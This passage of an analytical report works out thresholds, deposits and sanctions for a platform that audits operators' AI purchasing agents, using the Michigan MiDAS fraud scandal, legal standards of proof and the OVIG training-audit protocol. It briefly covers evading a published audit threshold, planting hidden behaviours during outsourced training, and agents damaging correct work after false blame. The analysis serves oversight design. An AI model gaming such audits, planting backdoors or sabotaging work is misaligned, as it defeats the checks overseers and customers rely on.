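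The penalty was two to four times the overpayment. The agency billed one claimant $7,095 for benefits plus a $28,380 penalty. Claimants had 30 days to appeal, but many learned of the finding only after the deadline because the agency had failed to notify them properly. The agency then seized tax refunds and wages.

Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the official count. Of 67,739 fraud cases, involving 49,910 people, 4,955 went through appeals. The agency reviewed the other 62,784:

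| How the agency decided the case | Cases reviewed | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| By computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Flagged by computer, then sent to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |
| Total | 62,784 | 70% |

Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported the often-quoted error rate of 93%, which comes from an earlier review of only some of the cases. The gap between 85% and 44% doesn't measure the benefit of human review, because although investigators may have prevented some errors, the agency may also have sent them stronger cases. In most of the reversed cases, the claimant had received too much money but hadn't intended fraud.

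Redress was slow even for people who responded in time. According to the Michigan Supreme Court's opinion in *Bauserman v. Unemployment Ins. Agency* (2022), the agency billed Grant Bauserman $19,910 in December 2014. He protested on time, but the agency took his tax refund in June 2015, before resolving the protest. In September 2015 it accepted that he had been entitled to his benefits and had misled nobody, and it later returned the money.

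By August 2017 the agency was refunding $20.8 million to people whose cases it had reversed. Compensation took much longer. Bauserman sued in September 2015, and *State of Michigan Announces Settlement of Civil Rights Class Action* (Michigan Department of Attorney General, 2022) put the settlement at $20 million. The settlement excluded anyone whose money the agency had first taken before 9 March 2015, because they had sued too late. *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (Michigan Department of Attorney General, 2024) reports that a court gave final approval in January 2024, more than eight years after the lawsuit began, with payments due by the end of March.

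Some of this also applies to AI agents. Software can send thousands of accusations at almost no cost to the accuser, while each recipient has to take time to answer. An operator may fail to answer only because the notice went to an address nobody reads. A reviewer also has to prove the specific accusation. MiDAS often found a real overpayment but wrongly inferred fraud. Similarly, 20 affiliated orders might show that an agent no longer follows its claimed policy without showing that the operator knew.

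The 70% figure doesn't apply to operators. It is the share of accusations that the agency later reversed, and calculating a false accusation rate from it would require the number of honest claimants. MiDAS also used fixed rules instead of a statistical threshold, so its record can't be used to judge how well a threshold of 20 would perform. Most of the people it accused had recently lost their jobs, whereas an operator is usually a business that has logs and can leave the market.

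### Notice, reply and compensation

MiDAS penalized people before they had responded to the allegations against them. The US Department of Labor told the agency in 2015 that claimants must have a chance to rebut an allegation before any finding of fraud, according to a later ruling in *Cahoo* by the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan. A similar rule for AI agents would lower C_F.

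Suppose the platform notifies the operator in confidence and imposes no sanction until it has considered the reply. The operator might respond with the agent's instructions or with earlier orders that the reviewer hasn't seen. If these replies clear 80% of falsely accused operators, every one of them still loses 30 answering the charge, but only 20% lose the other 170. C_F falls to 30 + 0.2 × 170 = 64.

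The required likelihood ratio is then 0.64 × 19, or about 12, so the reviewer can send a notice at 18 affiliated orders instead of 20. The detection rate rises from 54% to 73%. Five times as many honest operators receive a notice, but only a fifth of them are sanctioned, so the share of honest operators sanctioned stays at about 0.2%.

Eighteen orders alone are not enough to justify the sanction, because the posterior at that count is 47%, below the original cutoff of 2/3. If every deviating operator fails to clear itself, an unsuccessful reply raises the posterior to 82%, which is above the cutoff.

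The benefit disappears if the reply is easy to fake. The expected cost per review falls from 2.68 to 1.96 if no deviating operator avoids accusation with a false reply, but is 2.69 if one in five does. The platform should therefore ask for evidence that existed before the notice, since a warned operator can make its agent behave well for the next 100 orders.

The cost of a false accusation also depends on whether the accusation stays confidential. If customers hear of it and leave at once, the operator loses the 50 in contracts and the 25 in reputation even if the platform later clears the operator. C_F is then 124, and the threshold for sending a notice rises to 19.

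Reversible sanctions also lower C_F. If the platform holds the penalty in escrow until an appeal ends, an honest operator loses only the use of the money in the meantime. Taking only part of the stake at first limits the harm further. Permanent exclusion is much harder to undo, because customers will have found other suppliers by the time the operator returns.

Compensation reduces the operator's loss, but it is a transfer, so it leaves the immediate loss to society unchanged. Its main social benefit is keeping honest operators in the market, which requires paying them quickly. The claimants' lawyer told Bridge Michigan that class members would receive more than 100% of their losses, but a business that discounts future money at 10% a year would value a payment that arrives after eight years at less than half its face value.

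### Accusers who gain from accusing

An accuser who gets a share of the penalty has little reason to weigh the harm to an honest operator. Suppose a successful accusation earns the accuser 40 units, half of the penalty, and costs 10 to bring. Accusing then pays whenever the chance of success is above 25%. If the final ruling is always correct, the accuser will accuse any operator with at least 17 affiliated orders. At that threshold, 2.06% of honest operators would be accused, ten times as many as at a threshold of 20.

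A deposit that the accuser forfeits when the accusation fails can correct this. With a reward B, a deposit D and a cost c of bringing the accusation, accusing pays when the chance of success exceeds

(D + c) / (B + D).

The deposit has to be 50 for this to equal the reviewer's original cutoff of 2/3. If making an accusation were free, the expression would become D / (B + D), which has the same form as C_F / (C_F + C_M). The deposit and reward should then be in the same ratio as the costs of the two mistakes.

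The deposit works only if the ruling draws on evidence that the accuser doesn't already have. Suppose the platform just checks whether the count in the same 100 orders is 20 or more. The accuser can count the orders first, accuse only operators with 20 or more, and never lose a deposit. The accuser will also collect from some operators who were honest but unlucky. In Yao and colleagues' protocol, challengers also post a deposit, but the formula for a challenge to an honest provider leaves out the reward for winning by mistake. That omission hardly matters when mistakes are almost unknown, but it would matter a great deal under this rule, because some honest operators will reach 20 by chance.

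Whoever makes the ruling needs neutral incentives as well. In the protocol's random audits, committee members receive a fee if they clear the provider and a share of the penalty if they find it guilty. Yao and colleagues require both payments to exceed the cost of doing the work, but they don't require them to be equal. They assume that most committee members are honest. A platform that can't rely on an honest majority should pay the same amount for either verdict.

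A forfeited deposit can also fund compensation for the accused operator. If the platform passes on 30 of the 50 units, an operator that clears itself recovers what it spent on answering the charge. Paying the operator more than it lost would give it a reason to attract false accusations. However, a customer who overpaid on a single order may be unable to risk 50 units, so the platform could waive the deposit for accusers who give up any share of the penalty.

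## Estimating the deterrence lost when deviations are missed

This report has so far used an invented value of 100 units for C_M, the cost of a missed deviation. C_M consists of the harm that the deviating agent goes on to do and the further deviations by operators who conclude that they won't be caught.

The direct harm is fairly easy to estimate. The deviating purchasing agent places about 10 extra affiliated orders in every 100. If each extra order costs the customer 2 units more than the best alternative, and a missed agent continues for three more batches of 100 orders, the harm is 60 units.

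Lost deterrence is harder to estimate because it depends on what other operators would have done. Suppose 50 of 1,000 operators run deviating agents, and lowering the threshold from 20 affiliated orders to 19 would catch about five more of them. Suppose the change would also lead two operators to stop deviating, each of whom would have done 100 units of harm. The five extra detections would then prevent 200 units of harm, or 40 per detection, which brings C_M to 100.

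The figure of two is the weak point, since it depends on how many operators are nearly indifferent between deviating and staying honest. Kaplow (2012) points out in *Burden of Proof*, an article on how strong legal evidence should have to be, that some violations, perhaps price fixing, are worth about the same to everyone who commits them. For such violations, an expected sanction moderately below that value deters hardly anyone, while one slightly above it deters almost everyone. The reviewer needs to know at what point deviating stops being worthwhile before guessing how many operators a change of threshold would affect.

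### The deterrence condition

Let G be what the operator gains by deviating, D the detection rate and F the false accusation rate. Let S be the sanction, meaning everything that an accusation costs the operator. An operator that deviates expects to make G − D × S. One that stays honest expects to lose F × S. Honesty pays at least as well when

S × (D − F) ≥ G.

This is a rearranged form of Yao and colleagues' penalty formula. If the platform reviews only one batch in four, both rates fall to a quarter of their original values, so the sanction has to be four times as large.

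F appears in the condition because an operator that may be punished even if it is honest has less to lose by deviating. A false accusation rate of 5% therefore weakens deterrence by the same amount as a drop of five percentage points in the detection rate.

With the earlier loss of 200 units per accusation, a threshold of 20 deters any operator that would gain less than 200 × 0.538, or about 108 units. A threshold of 15 would deter gains of up to 169. (If the operator lost only the 80-unit penalty and none of its contracts or reputation, a threshold of 20 would deter gains of up to 43.)

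The threshold that deters most is the one with the largest gap between D and F. When another count is allowed to trigger an accusation, D rises by the probability of that count under the deviating policy, and F rises by its probability under the claimed policy. The gap therefore grows whenever the ratio of the first probability to the second, the likelihood ratio, is above 1. For the purchasing agent, the ratio first exceeds 1 at 15 affiliated orders, so the best threshold for deterrence alone is 15. Kaplow's *On the Optimal Burden of Proof* (2012), the mathematical companion to his article, derives the same condition for a model in which people choose only between a harmful act and doing nothing.

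The Bayes rule gave 20 because it answers a different question. It takes the share of deviating agents as given and minimises the cost of mistakes about them. The deterrence rule ignores that share, and it counts a false accusation only as a weaker incentive to be honest, leaving out the harm to the operator. The sanctions needed at each threshold show how much this omission matters:

| Accuse at this count or above | D − F | Sanction needed, as a multiple of the gain | Honest operator's expected penalty, as a share of the gain |
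|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 84.7% | 1.18 | 8.6% |
| 16 | 83.2% | 1.20 | 4.8% |
| 18 | 71.9% | 1.39 | 1.4% |
| 20 | 53.8% | 1.86 | 0.4% |
| 22 | 34.6% | 2.89 | 0.1% |

Raising the accusation threshold from 15 to 20 requires a sanction 58% larger to deter the same operators, but it cuts the honest operator's expected penalty to less than a twentieth of what it was. A platform that is free to raise its sanctions therefore has little reason to set the threshold at 15.

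### The same condition in outsourced training

Su, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *OVIG*, apply a fuller version to firms that pay an outside provider to train an AI model. The provider posts a deposit and commits to saved snapshots of the training. A random draw then picks some stretches of it, and a committee reruns them. The committee compares gradients, the numbers that determine how training changes the model, with a tolerance measured on honest runs. If any stretch fails, the provider forfeits its reward and part of its deposit, called the slash. Honest training is the more profitable choice when

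(D − F) × (reward + slash) > cost saved by cheating + (1 − D) × private value of cheating.

The private value might be the benefit of planting a hidden behaviour in the model. The provider gets this benefit only if the audit misses the deviation, so the value is multiplied by 1 − D.

Suppose the reward is 100, honest training costs 70, and cheating costs 40 and has a private value of 50. Su and colleagues assume a false accusation rate of 0.5%. At that rate, the slash has to exceed 11 to deter cheating if the audit detects 50% of cheats, and 689 if it samples so little of the training that it detects only 10%.

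The 0.5% applies to a whole task, and it could be too low. In most of Su and colleagues' tests with the looser tolerance meant for actual use, at most 0.1% of honest stretches failed. But when they measured the tolerance on one dataset and applied it to another, up to 1.1% failed. If failures were independent, an audit of 20 stretches at that rate would reject about 20% of honest providers. In the example with 50% detection, the slash would then have to exceed 83, and an honest provider facing it would expect to lose about 7 units on the job.

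### Whether false accusations really weaken deterrence

Economists disagree about whether to subtract F. The traditional view, which goes back to a 1986 paper by Ivan Png, is that convicting an innocent person harms deterrence as much as acquitting a guilty one. Lando (2006), in *Does Wrongful Conviction Lower Deterrence?*, objected that this confuses two kinds of mistake. A court can be wrong about whether an act was a crime, or it can convict the wrong person of a crime that did happen. In an example from Lando's working paper, someone who decides against committing a murder needn't fear a wrongful conviction for it, because no murder will have taken place. That person might still be convicted of a murder someone else committed, but committing one wouldn't remove that risk.

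Garoupa and Rizzolli (2012) replied that Lando's claim holds only in very limited circumstances. *Wrongful Convictions, Deterrence, and Stigma Dilution* adds a reason to expect harm even from mistakes of identity. When a criminal record damages someone's reputation, frequent wrongful convictions make the record less informative, so the guilty have less to fear from it. The same could happen on a platform where customers start to see accusations as bad luck.

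For the purchasing agent, a false accusation based on the count of orders is a mistake about the act, because no deviation occurred. At a threshold of 20, an honest operator has a 0.2% chance of being accused, and deviating raises that chance to 54%. The condition must therefore include F, the chance of a false accusation. Without F, accusing everyone would maximise deterrence.

If the platform mixed up two operators' logs, Lando would be nearly right. Suppose this happens to 1% of operators, whether or not they deviate, and that no operator is penalized twice. The mix-ups raise an honest operator's risk by 1 percentage point but a deviating operator's by only 0.46 points, since the platform would have accused most deviating operators anyway. The gap between the two risks shrinks by about half a point.

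The dispute has little practical effect at strict thresholds. Eliminating every false accusation would widen the gap by only 0.2 points at a threshold of 20, from 53.8 to 54.0, but by more than 7 points at a threshold of 15.

### Why not a higher threshold and a heavier sanction?

If moving from 15 to 20 helps honest operators so much, the platform might go beyond 20. The economist James Mirrlees made the classic argument for this in the 1970s, using the case of an employer who sees workers' results but not their effort. When extremely bad results are vastly more likely from a shirker than from a diligent worker, the employer can punish only those results, very harshly. The threat still deters shirking, and diligent workers are almost never punished.

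Kaplow similarly concludes that courts can raise the sanction and the evidence threshold together to hold deterrence constant while chilling less honest activity. The purchasing agent example shows why. With equal numbers of honest and deviating agents, 0.37 honest agents are accused for every 100 deviating ones at a threshold of 20, and a heavier sanction falls on the two groups in that same ratio. Lowering the threshold to 19 instead adds accusations against agents with exactly 19 affiliated orders, among whom there are 2.7 honest agents for every 100 deviating ones.

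The logical conclusion of this argument is to accuse agents only when they reach 30 affiliated orders. Only about one honest agent in 41 million would reach that count. But the platform would catch 1.1% of deviating agents, so deterring deviation would require a sanction 89 times the gain.

Few operators could pay that. In *OVIG* the slash can't exceed the deposit, and Kaplow mentions the related problem of defendants too poor to pay a judgment. If deviating gains an operator 100 units and its stake is 150, the platform can't deter it with a threshold above 18 unless the operator would also lose something else when accused. Requiring a larger stake would keep small honest firms out of the market. The threshold has to be even lower to deter an operator that can deviate in many batches before it loses one stake.

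The penalty would also be disproportionate, because of every 89 operators that did the same thing, 88 would keep their gains and one would lose 89 times that amount. Kaplow acknowledges that the case for maximal sanctions conflicts with what legal systems do. If a platform would hesitate to impose such a penalty, it can't rely on the threat of it to deter operators.

Mirrlees's argument also requires accurate knowledge of very rare events. Suppose that in one honest batch in 1,000 the agent picks the affiliated supplier 30% of the time for an innocent reason, such as a rival running out of stock. The reviewer would struggle to notice this in ordinary data, but it changes the comparison:

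| Accuse at this count or above | Sanction needed, as a multiple of the gain | Honest operator's expected penalty if every honest batch follows the 10% policy | The same if one honest batch in 1,000 runs at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.86 | 0.37% | 0.55% |
| 22 | 2.89 | 0.09% | 0.37% |
| 25 | 7.6 | 0.01% | 0.69% |
| 30 | 89 | 0.0002% | 5.0% |

The last column allows for the slightly larger sanctions that the extra false accusations require. Raising the threshold beyond about 22 now makes honest operators worse off, because the unusual batches still reach 30 more than half the time and the sanction is much larger by then. A platform that doesn't know how its honest agents behave in one batch out of 1,000 should set its threshold well below the optimum calculated from its model.

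### Weighing deterrence against chilling

Kaplow's main model fixes the sanction and asks where the threshold should be. The authorities scrutinise a share of all acts, some harmful and some benign, and sanction anyone whose evidence exceeds the threshold. People act when their benefit is greater than the expected sanction. A slightly lower threshold raises the expected sanction for everyone, which has a benefit and a cost:

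- benefit = harmful acts deterred × (harm of each − private benefit of each)
- cost = benign acts chilled × private benefit of each

The private benefit is subtracted from the harm because deterring an act also has a cost. For example, a factory that stops polluting has to pay for cleaner production. The threshold is best when the benefit and the cost are equal.

In Kaplow's example, a lower threshold raises the expected sanction on harmful acts from 100 to 110. This deters people who would have gained between 100 and 110, an average of about 105. If each act does 300 units of harm, deterring it is worth about 195. For benign acts, the expected sanction rises from 10 to 12, so the acts that people give up were worth about 11 each.

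These figures imply a likelihood ratio. If the authorities scrutinise both kinds of act equally and impose the same sanction, the expected sanction rises by 10 for harmful acts and 2 for benign ones because the newly sufficient evidence is five times as probable after a harmful act. Whether 5 is the right place to stop depends on how many people are near the point of indifference. Let N_H be the number of harmful acts deterred by each extra unit of expected sanction, and N_B the number of benign acts chilled. The benefit is 10 × N_H × 195 and the cost is 2 × N_B × 11. They are equal when N_B is about 89 times N_H. More generally, with these values per act, the threshold is right when

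likelihood ratio at the threshold = (N_B × 11) / (N_H × 195).

The same method applies to the purchasing agent. Suppose an accusation costs any operator 200 units and a deviation does 300 units of harm. Lowering the threshold from 20 to 19 raises a deviating operator's expected sanction from 108 to 128, and an honest one's from 0.40 to 0.92. The operators this deters would have gained about 118 from deviating, so each deviation deterred is worth about 300 − 118 = 182. Each honest operator driven out loses a profit of only about 0.66 on the batch. The lower threshold is worthwhile unless it drives out more than about 280 honest batches for every deviation it deters.

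That seems to favour 19, but it leaves out customers. In Kaplow's model, benign acts affect only the people who do them, although he notes that the model could easily include effects on others. If each honest batch is also worth 20 units to customers, the total loss per lost batch is 20.66 units, and the break-even figure falls from about 280 batches to nine. A reviewer who wants to use Kaplow's rule should therefore focus mainly on estimating what customers lose when honest operators leave.

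Only operators near the point of indifference affect this calculation. Those that would deviate whatever the threshold don't affect it, however numerous they are. Kaplow therefore finds that the optimum generally differs from any rule based on the posterior, including the legal standard of "more likely than not". But his basic model treats the sanction purely as a threat. When a platform suspends a deviating purchasing agent, it also prevents the next 60 units of harm, even if no threat would have deterred the agent's operator. The prior still matters for the part of C_M that comes from this prevented harm.

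The threshold also depends on what prompts the review. In a variant of the model, authorities investigate only after someone notices harm, as a platform would if it reviewed purchasing agents only after a supplier had shown that it lost orders unfairly. Each deviation deterred then saves the cost of an investigation and spares honest people the risk of being wrongly implicated, which favours a lower threshold. In this variant, the case for heavier sanctions and stricter evidence can now fail when extra enforcement effort increases scrutiny of guilty people by a larger proportion than scrutiny of innocent people.

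### When deterrence changes the prior

The Bayes rule treats the prior as fixed, but deterrence is supposed to lower it. Suppose the platform accuses at 20 affiliated orders and this reduces the share of deviating agents from 5% to 1%. If the platform still requires a posterior of 2/3, the required likelihood ratio rises from 38 to 198. This raises the threshold to 22 orders and lowers the detection rate from 54% to 35%. With a loss of 200 units per accusation, the platform now deters gains of up to only 69 units instead of 108, which weakens the deterrence that had reduced deviations.

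This can go wrong if, for example, 1% of operators would gain 150 units by deviating, 4% would gain 100 and the rest would gain nothing. A threshold of 20 deters the 4% but not the 1%. Seeing that only 1% deviate, the platform moves to 22, and the 4% start deviating again. The platform then sees 5% deviate and goes back to 20. A threshold of 21 isn't stable either, because it deters only gains of up to 88.

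The expected cost can be calculated with a C_F of 200 and a C_M of 60. C_M includes only direct harm because the example already counts the deviations that operators forgo. These values give a posterior cutoff of 77% and the same thresholds of 20 and 22. With 1% of agents deviating, moving the threshold from 20 to 22 appears to reduce the expected cost per review from 0.67 to 0.45, but the cost rises to 2.02 once operators respond to the change.

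If operators and the platform anticipated each other, the cycle might settle. The platform would always accuse agents with 21 or more affiliated orders and would accuse those with exactly 20 about 61% of the time. Operators with a gain of 100 would then be indifferent between deviating and complying, and enough of them would deviate to bring the share of agents that deviate to 3.8%, almost four times the share under a fixed threshold of 20. At 3.8%, an agent with exactly 20 affiliated orders has a 77% posterior probability of having deviated, which makes the platform indifferent between accusing it and not.

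Pei and Strulovici (2020), in *Crime Aggregation, Deterrence, and Witness Credibility*, found the same limit in a model with a potential offender, witnesses who may face retaliation, and a judge who convicts when the posterior probability of guilt exceeds a fixed threshold. The judge can't deter every offence, because if nobody offended, no accusation would be believable enough to convict, and the potential offender would then gain from offending. With a single witness, though, offences become extremely rare as the punishment grows, so a fixed posterior standard doesn't rule out strong deterrence.

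Heavy punishment can backfire when the judge combines several accusations to decide whether the defendant committed at least one offence. In Pei and Strulovici's model with two witnesses, a judge facing a heavy punishment convicts only if both accuse the defendant, so the offender commits at most one offence. A witness who sees that offence expects the other to stay silent and fears retaliation after an acquittal. Accusations become uninformative and offences become frequent, and a milder punishment can deter more. A platform that relies on complaints from suppliers might have this problem, but one that counts orders in a log would not.

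The simplest remedy for the feedback is to choose the threshold in advance and keep it. The platform compares the outcomes of thresholds of 20 and 22, including how operators would respond to each, and announces 20. It can revise the threshold when costs or technology change, but shouldn't raise it merely because few agents deviate.

Keeping that promise can require the platform to accuse an operator that is probably honest. With a 1% prior, an agent with exactly 20 affiliated orders has a posterior of only 46%, and about 27% of all the platform's accusations would be false. The platform will be tempted to make an exception, and operators will expect it to. Writing the threshold into the contract and giving the decision to someone who can't change it would make the promise more credible. The confidential notice and right of reply described earlier would also help, since an honest operator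 could clear itself before any sanction.

A published threshold also lets an operator evade detection if it knows which 100 orders the platform will count. Its agent can pick the affiliate 19 times in those orders and then stop, which keeps almost all the gain and cuts the detection rate to zero. *OVIG* avoids this by choosing the stretches to audit after the provider has committed to its records. Similarly, the platform could announce the threshold of 20 but draw the 100 orders at random from several thousand after the agent has placed them.

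### Experiments on mistaken and unpredictable punishment

All these calculations assume that people respond to the expected sanction. Rizzolli and Stanca (2012), in *Judicial Errors and Crime Deterrence*, tested this in two laboratory experiments. Participants chose whether to steal money from others, and the experimenters varied the probability that a thief would go unpunished and the probability that an honest participant would be punished.

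Both kinds of error led to more theft, and mistaken punishment had the stronger effect. Risk aversion may explain the difference. Someone who hasn't stolen is poorer than someone who has, so the same fine hurts them more, and reducing the risk of a mistaken fine is worth more than an equal reduction in the risk of a deserved one. When Rizzolli and Stanca held the expected utility gain from stealing (the gain adjusted for attitudes to risk) constant, the difference between the two errors disappeared. They found no sign that participants were especially averse to unjust punishment.

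This supports subtracting F in the deterrence condition, at least for mistakes about the act, and suggests giving F extra weight when operators are small firms that can't easily absorb a loss. But laboratory experiments involve small sums, and a large company may be much closer to indifferent about risk.

*The cost of noise* (Salahshour, Oberhauser and Smerlak, 2021) reports an experiment on punishment of unpredictable size. The analysis covered 320 people from 41 countries, who played an online game in 80 groups of four. In each of 20 scored rounds, every player received 10 units and chose how many to put into a shared pot. The experimenters doubled the pot and divided it equally, so the group did best if everyone gave everything, but each unit a player gave returned only half a unit to that player. Players then saw what the others had given and could pay to fine them. Each unit spent on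 a fine took exactly 3 units from its target in the control groups, and between 0 and 6 units, still averaging 3, in the noisiest groups.

| | Fixed fines | Noisiest fines |
|---|---|---|
| Average payoff per player per round | 10.1 | 5.6 |
| Players giving 8 units or more | 62% | 31% |
| Chance of punishing at least one player | 35% | 53% |
| Average amount spent on punishing people who gave more than the punisher | 0.42 | 0.93 |

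People gave less and fined each other more when fines were unpredictable, even though the average fine per unit spent was the same. A rational player who cared only about expected money would have had no reason to behave differently. Salahshour and colleagues suggest that unpredictable fines felt unfair and provoked spiteful ones. However, they didn't design the experiment to test this, and they cite earlier work that found no such effect.

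The noise affected the size of the fine rather than who received it, so the experiment provides little evidence about false accusations. It is more relevant to Mirrlees's proposal, under which punishment is rare, enormous and largely a matter of luck. But the players fined each other, and much of the damage came from retaliation. A platform that applies a published rule wouldn't give operators the same opportunity to retaliate, so the drop in players' payoffs can't be used to estimate the effect on operators.

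### Whom a sanction deters when the actor is a model

In both experiments, the people who made the choices also bore the punishment. With an AI agent, a language model chooses the supplier, but the operator bears the sanction. The deterrence condition still applies to an operator that instructs its agent to favour the affiliate, because the operator can compare the gain with the expected sanction before instructing it. Su and colleagues likewise assume that their providers are economically rational.

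An agent might also start favouring the affiliate without instruction, for example after the model's developer releases an update. A sanction can't deter a decision the operator never made, but it gives the operator a reason to check the agent. Suppose accidental deviation earns the operator nothing, and regular checks would reduce its probability from 5% to 1%. With a threshold of 20 and a loss of 200 per accusation, the checks save the operator 0.04 × 0.538 × 200, or 4.3 units per review, so the operator will pay for them if they cost less than that. At a threshold of 22, they save only 2.8 units.

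The developer loses nothing directly when a platform takes an operator's stake. It has a reason to act only if operators switch to other models or have contracts that make the developer share the loss, and in either case operators would need to trace the deviation to the model. Yet the developer may be able to fix the problem most cheaply. If 1,000 operators each spend 4 units on checks, they spend 4,000 units per review, while a single test of the update before its release might cost a small fraction of that. Sanctioning only operators could therefore lead to a great deal of duplicated checking.

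The agent itself has no stake to lose, so the sanction can influence its choices only if people act, for example by retraining the model or adding a warning to its instructions. A warning might make the agent follow the claimed policy, but it might also make it avoid the affiliate or stop at 19 orders. The agents that Mao and colleagues tested often damaged correct work when someone falsely blamed them, so an operator should test a warning's effects before relying on it.

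## Translating legal standards of proof into error rates

A platform that doesn't want to estimate costs could borrow a legal standard of proof and accuse an operator when deviation is "more likely than not". Operators might accept a familiar phrase more readily than a formula. But reviewers can't tell from the phrase how many affiliated orders are enough, and those who apply it faithfully can have very different error rates.

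American courts use three main standards of proof. In an ordinary civil case, the claimant must prove the facts by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that they are more likely true than not. Some civil claims, including fraud in many states and the termination of parental rights, require clear and convincing evidence. Criminal convictions require proof beyond a reasonable doubt. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Standards of Proof in Federal Criminal Law*, judges have suggested that this means being "firmly convinced" of the defendant's guilt.

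*Legal Standards By The Numbers* (2016) reports how 124 judges at training conferences expressed standards of proof as probabilities. Their answers averaged 54.4% for preponderance of the evidence, 73.4% for clear and convincing evidence, and 90.1% for reasonable doubt. In McCauliff's 1982 survey of federal judges, the averages were 56.0% for preponderance and 90.3% for reasonable doubt.

Individual judges disagree more than these averages suggest. In a survey published in 1971, about a third equated reasonable doubt with 100% certainty, a third with 90% or 95%, and a third with 80%. A judge who insisted on 100% could never find against an operator based on a count of orders, because an honest agent can produce any count. Jurors in the same research hardly distinguished the standards, averaging 7.9 out of 10 for reasonable doubt and 7.3 for preponderance.

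That survey later helped decide a 2004 case in which the District of Columbia Court of Appeals overturned a robbery finding that rested on one eyewitness, who had put her certainty at "seven or eight" out of ten. The majority noted that few judges would accept 80% as proof beyond a reasonable doubt. A dissenting judge called the attempt to quantify the standard "a search for fool's gold". Another weakness of the comparison is that a witness's confidence in her memory is not the probability of guilt, which also depends on how often equally confident witnesses are right.

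### Does preponderance divide the errors equally?

Courts usually defend preponderance by saying that in a civil case a mistake in the claimant's favour is no worse than a mistake in the defendant's. If so, the Bayes formula gives a cutoff of 50%. The US Supreme Court said in *Grogan v. Garner* (1991) that the standard leads to a "roughly equal allocation of the risk of error between litigants". Kaplow, who collected these statements, found little argument behind them. He suspects that 50% is appealing largely because it is the obvious number to pick.

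The Supreme Court's claim is easy to test on the purchasing agent. Suppose the platform accuses whenever the posterior probability of deviation is above 50%, and reviews 1,000 agents:

| Share of agents deviating | Accuse at this count or above | False accusation rate | Share of deviations missed | Honest agents accused | Deviating agents missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12 | 29.7% | 1.3% | 30 | 11 |
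| 50% | 15 | 7.3% | 8.0% | 36 | 40 |
| 5% | 19 | 0.46% | 36.2% | 4 | 18 |
| 1% | 21 | 0.08% | 55.9% | 0.8 | 5.6 |

A deviating agent's chance of escaping and an honest agent's chance of being accused are about equal only when half of all agents deviate. If 5% deviate, the chance of escaping is about 80 times the chance of a false accusation. If 90% deviate, most of the mistakes are accusations of honest operators, although only 100 of the 1,000 operators are honest.

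The 50% cutoff does produce the fewest total mistakes. When 5% of agents deviate, a threshold of 19 leads to about 22 mistakes per 1,000 agents, compared with 73 at a threshold of 15. That is a good reason to use this cutoff if all mistakes are equally bad and the threshold doesn't affect how anyone behaves.

Stricter standards vary just as much. This table uses the judges' average probabilities from 2016 as posterior cutoffs, with the false accusation rate in brackets:

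| Standard | Half of agents deviate | 5% deviate | 1% deviate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preponderance (54.4%) | 15 (7.3%) | 19 (0.46%) | 21 (0.08%) |
| Clear and convincing (73.4%) | 16 (4.0%) | 20 (0.20%) | 22 (0.03%) |
| Beyond reasonable doubt (90.1%) | 18 (1.0%) | 21 (0.08%) | 23 (0.01%) |

If half of all agents deviate, a platform that requires proof beyond a reasonable doubt accuses 1.0% of honest operators. If only 5% deviate, a platform that uses the weaker preponderance standard accuses less than half that share. Promising operators a legal standard therefore doesn't guarantee them a particular error rate.

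### Blackstone's ten to one

The English jurist William Blackstone wrote in the 1760s that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Many legal scholars have read this as a standard of proof. They reasoned that if ten wrongful acquittals are acceptable for each wrongful conviction, jurors should convict when they are at least 10/11, or 91%, certain of guilt.

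DeKay (1996), in *The Difference between Blackstone-Like Error Ratios and Probabilistic Standards of Proof*, showed that this doesn't follow. For the purchasing agent, with D as the detection rate, F as the false accusation rate and π as the prior, the number of deviating agents missed for each honest one accused is

(π / (1 − π)) × ((1 − D) / F).

A posterior cutoff fixes the odds that an agent exactly at the threshold has deviated, but it doesn't fix the ratio of false accusations to missed deviations. That ratio depends on all the agents above and below the threshold, so it varies with how many agents deviate and how well the evidence separates them from the rest.

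A review with no evidence at all makes this clear. The posterior is then the same as the prior. If 95% of agents deviate, the 91% rule accuses everyone, which means 50 false accusations per 1,000 agents and no missed deviations. If 5% deviate, it accuses nobody and misses 50. With evidence from 100 orders, the same rule gives these results:

| Share of agents deviating | Accuse at this count or above | Deviating agents missed for each honest agent accused |
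|---|---|---|
| 90% | 15 | 10 |
| 50% | 18 | 27 |
| 5% | 21 | 36 |
| 1% | 24 | 207 |

The first row matches Blackstone's ratio by coincidence.

DeKay blamed the wish for a particular error ratio, not the use of probabilities. One of Kaplow's examples shows why such ratios mislead. Suppose police ticket parked cars at random, and a court upholds each ticket on a coin toss. Paying the meter then doesn't change a driver's chance of a fine, so nobody pays and every fined driver is guilty. A system that deterred nearly every violation would look terrible by such a ratio, because almost everyone left to accuse would be innocent.

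Ten to one makes more sense as a ratio of harms than as a ratio of errors. If a false accusation does ten times as much harm as a missed deviation, accusing only when the probability of a deviation is at least 91% minimises the expected harm, whatever error ratio results. Cullerne Bown (2018), in *The Criminal Justice System as a Problem in Binary Classification*, regards DeKay's argument as unrefuted but still uses Blackstone's ratio in the F-measure, a formula from research on search engines, to give each legal policy a single score.

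Laudan (2018), in *Different Strokes for Different Folks*, tried to estimate the costs from crime data. He assumed that a serial offender whom a court wrongly acquits will commit 1.2 serious crimes in the three years he would have spent in prison. He counted a wrongful conviction as 2.2 harms, one to the convicted person and 1.2 from the real culprit, who stays free. The cutoff for conviction is then 2.2 / (2.2 + 1.2), or 65%. For first-time offenders, who reoffend about a third as often, it is 85%. Laudan concluded that courts should keep the reasonable doubt standard for first-time offenders and use clear and convincing evidence for serial ones. He pointed out that the premise that a wrongful conviction is worse than a wrongful acquittal justifies only a standard above 50%.

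Laudan's figures treat a wrongful conviction as no worse for its victim than an average serious crime, which many people would reject. They also don't apply to the purchasing agent, because no real culprit stays free when a reviewer mistakes luck for deviation. Without the harm done by culprits who stay free, Laudan's cutoff for serial offenders would fall from 65% to 45%.

### Reading preponderance as a likelihood ratio

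Some legal scholars think the 50% cutoff misstates the preponderance standard. Cheng (2013) argued that the standard should be a ratio of probabilities instead of an absolute threshold. Lando, in *When is the Preponderance of the Evidence Standard Optimal?*, similarly distinguishes standards based on the probability of guilt from standards based on the evidence.

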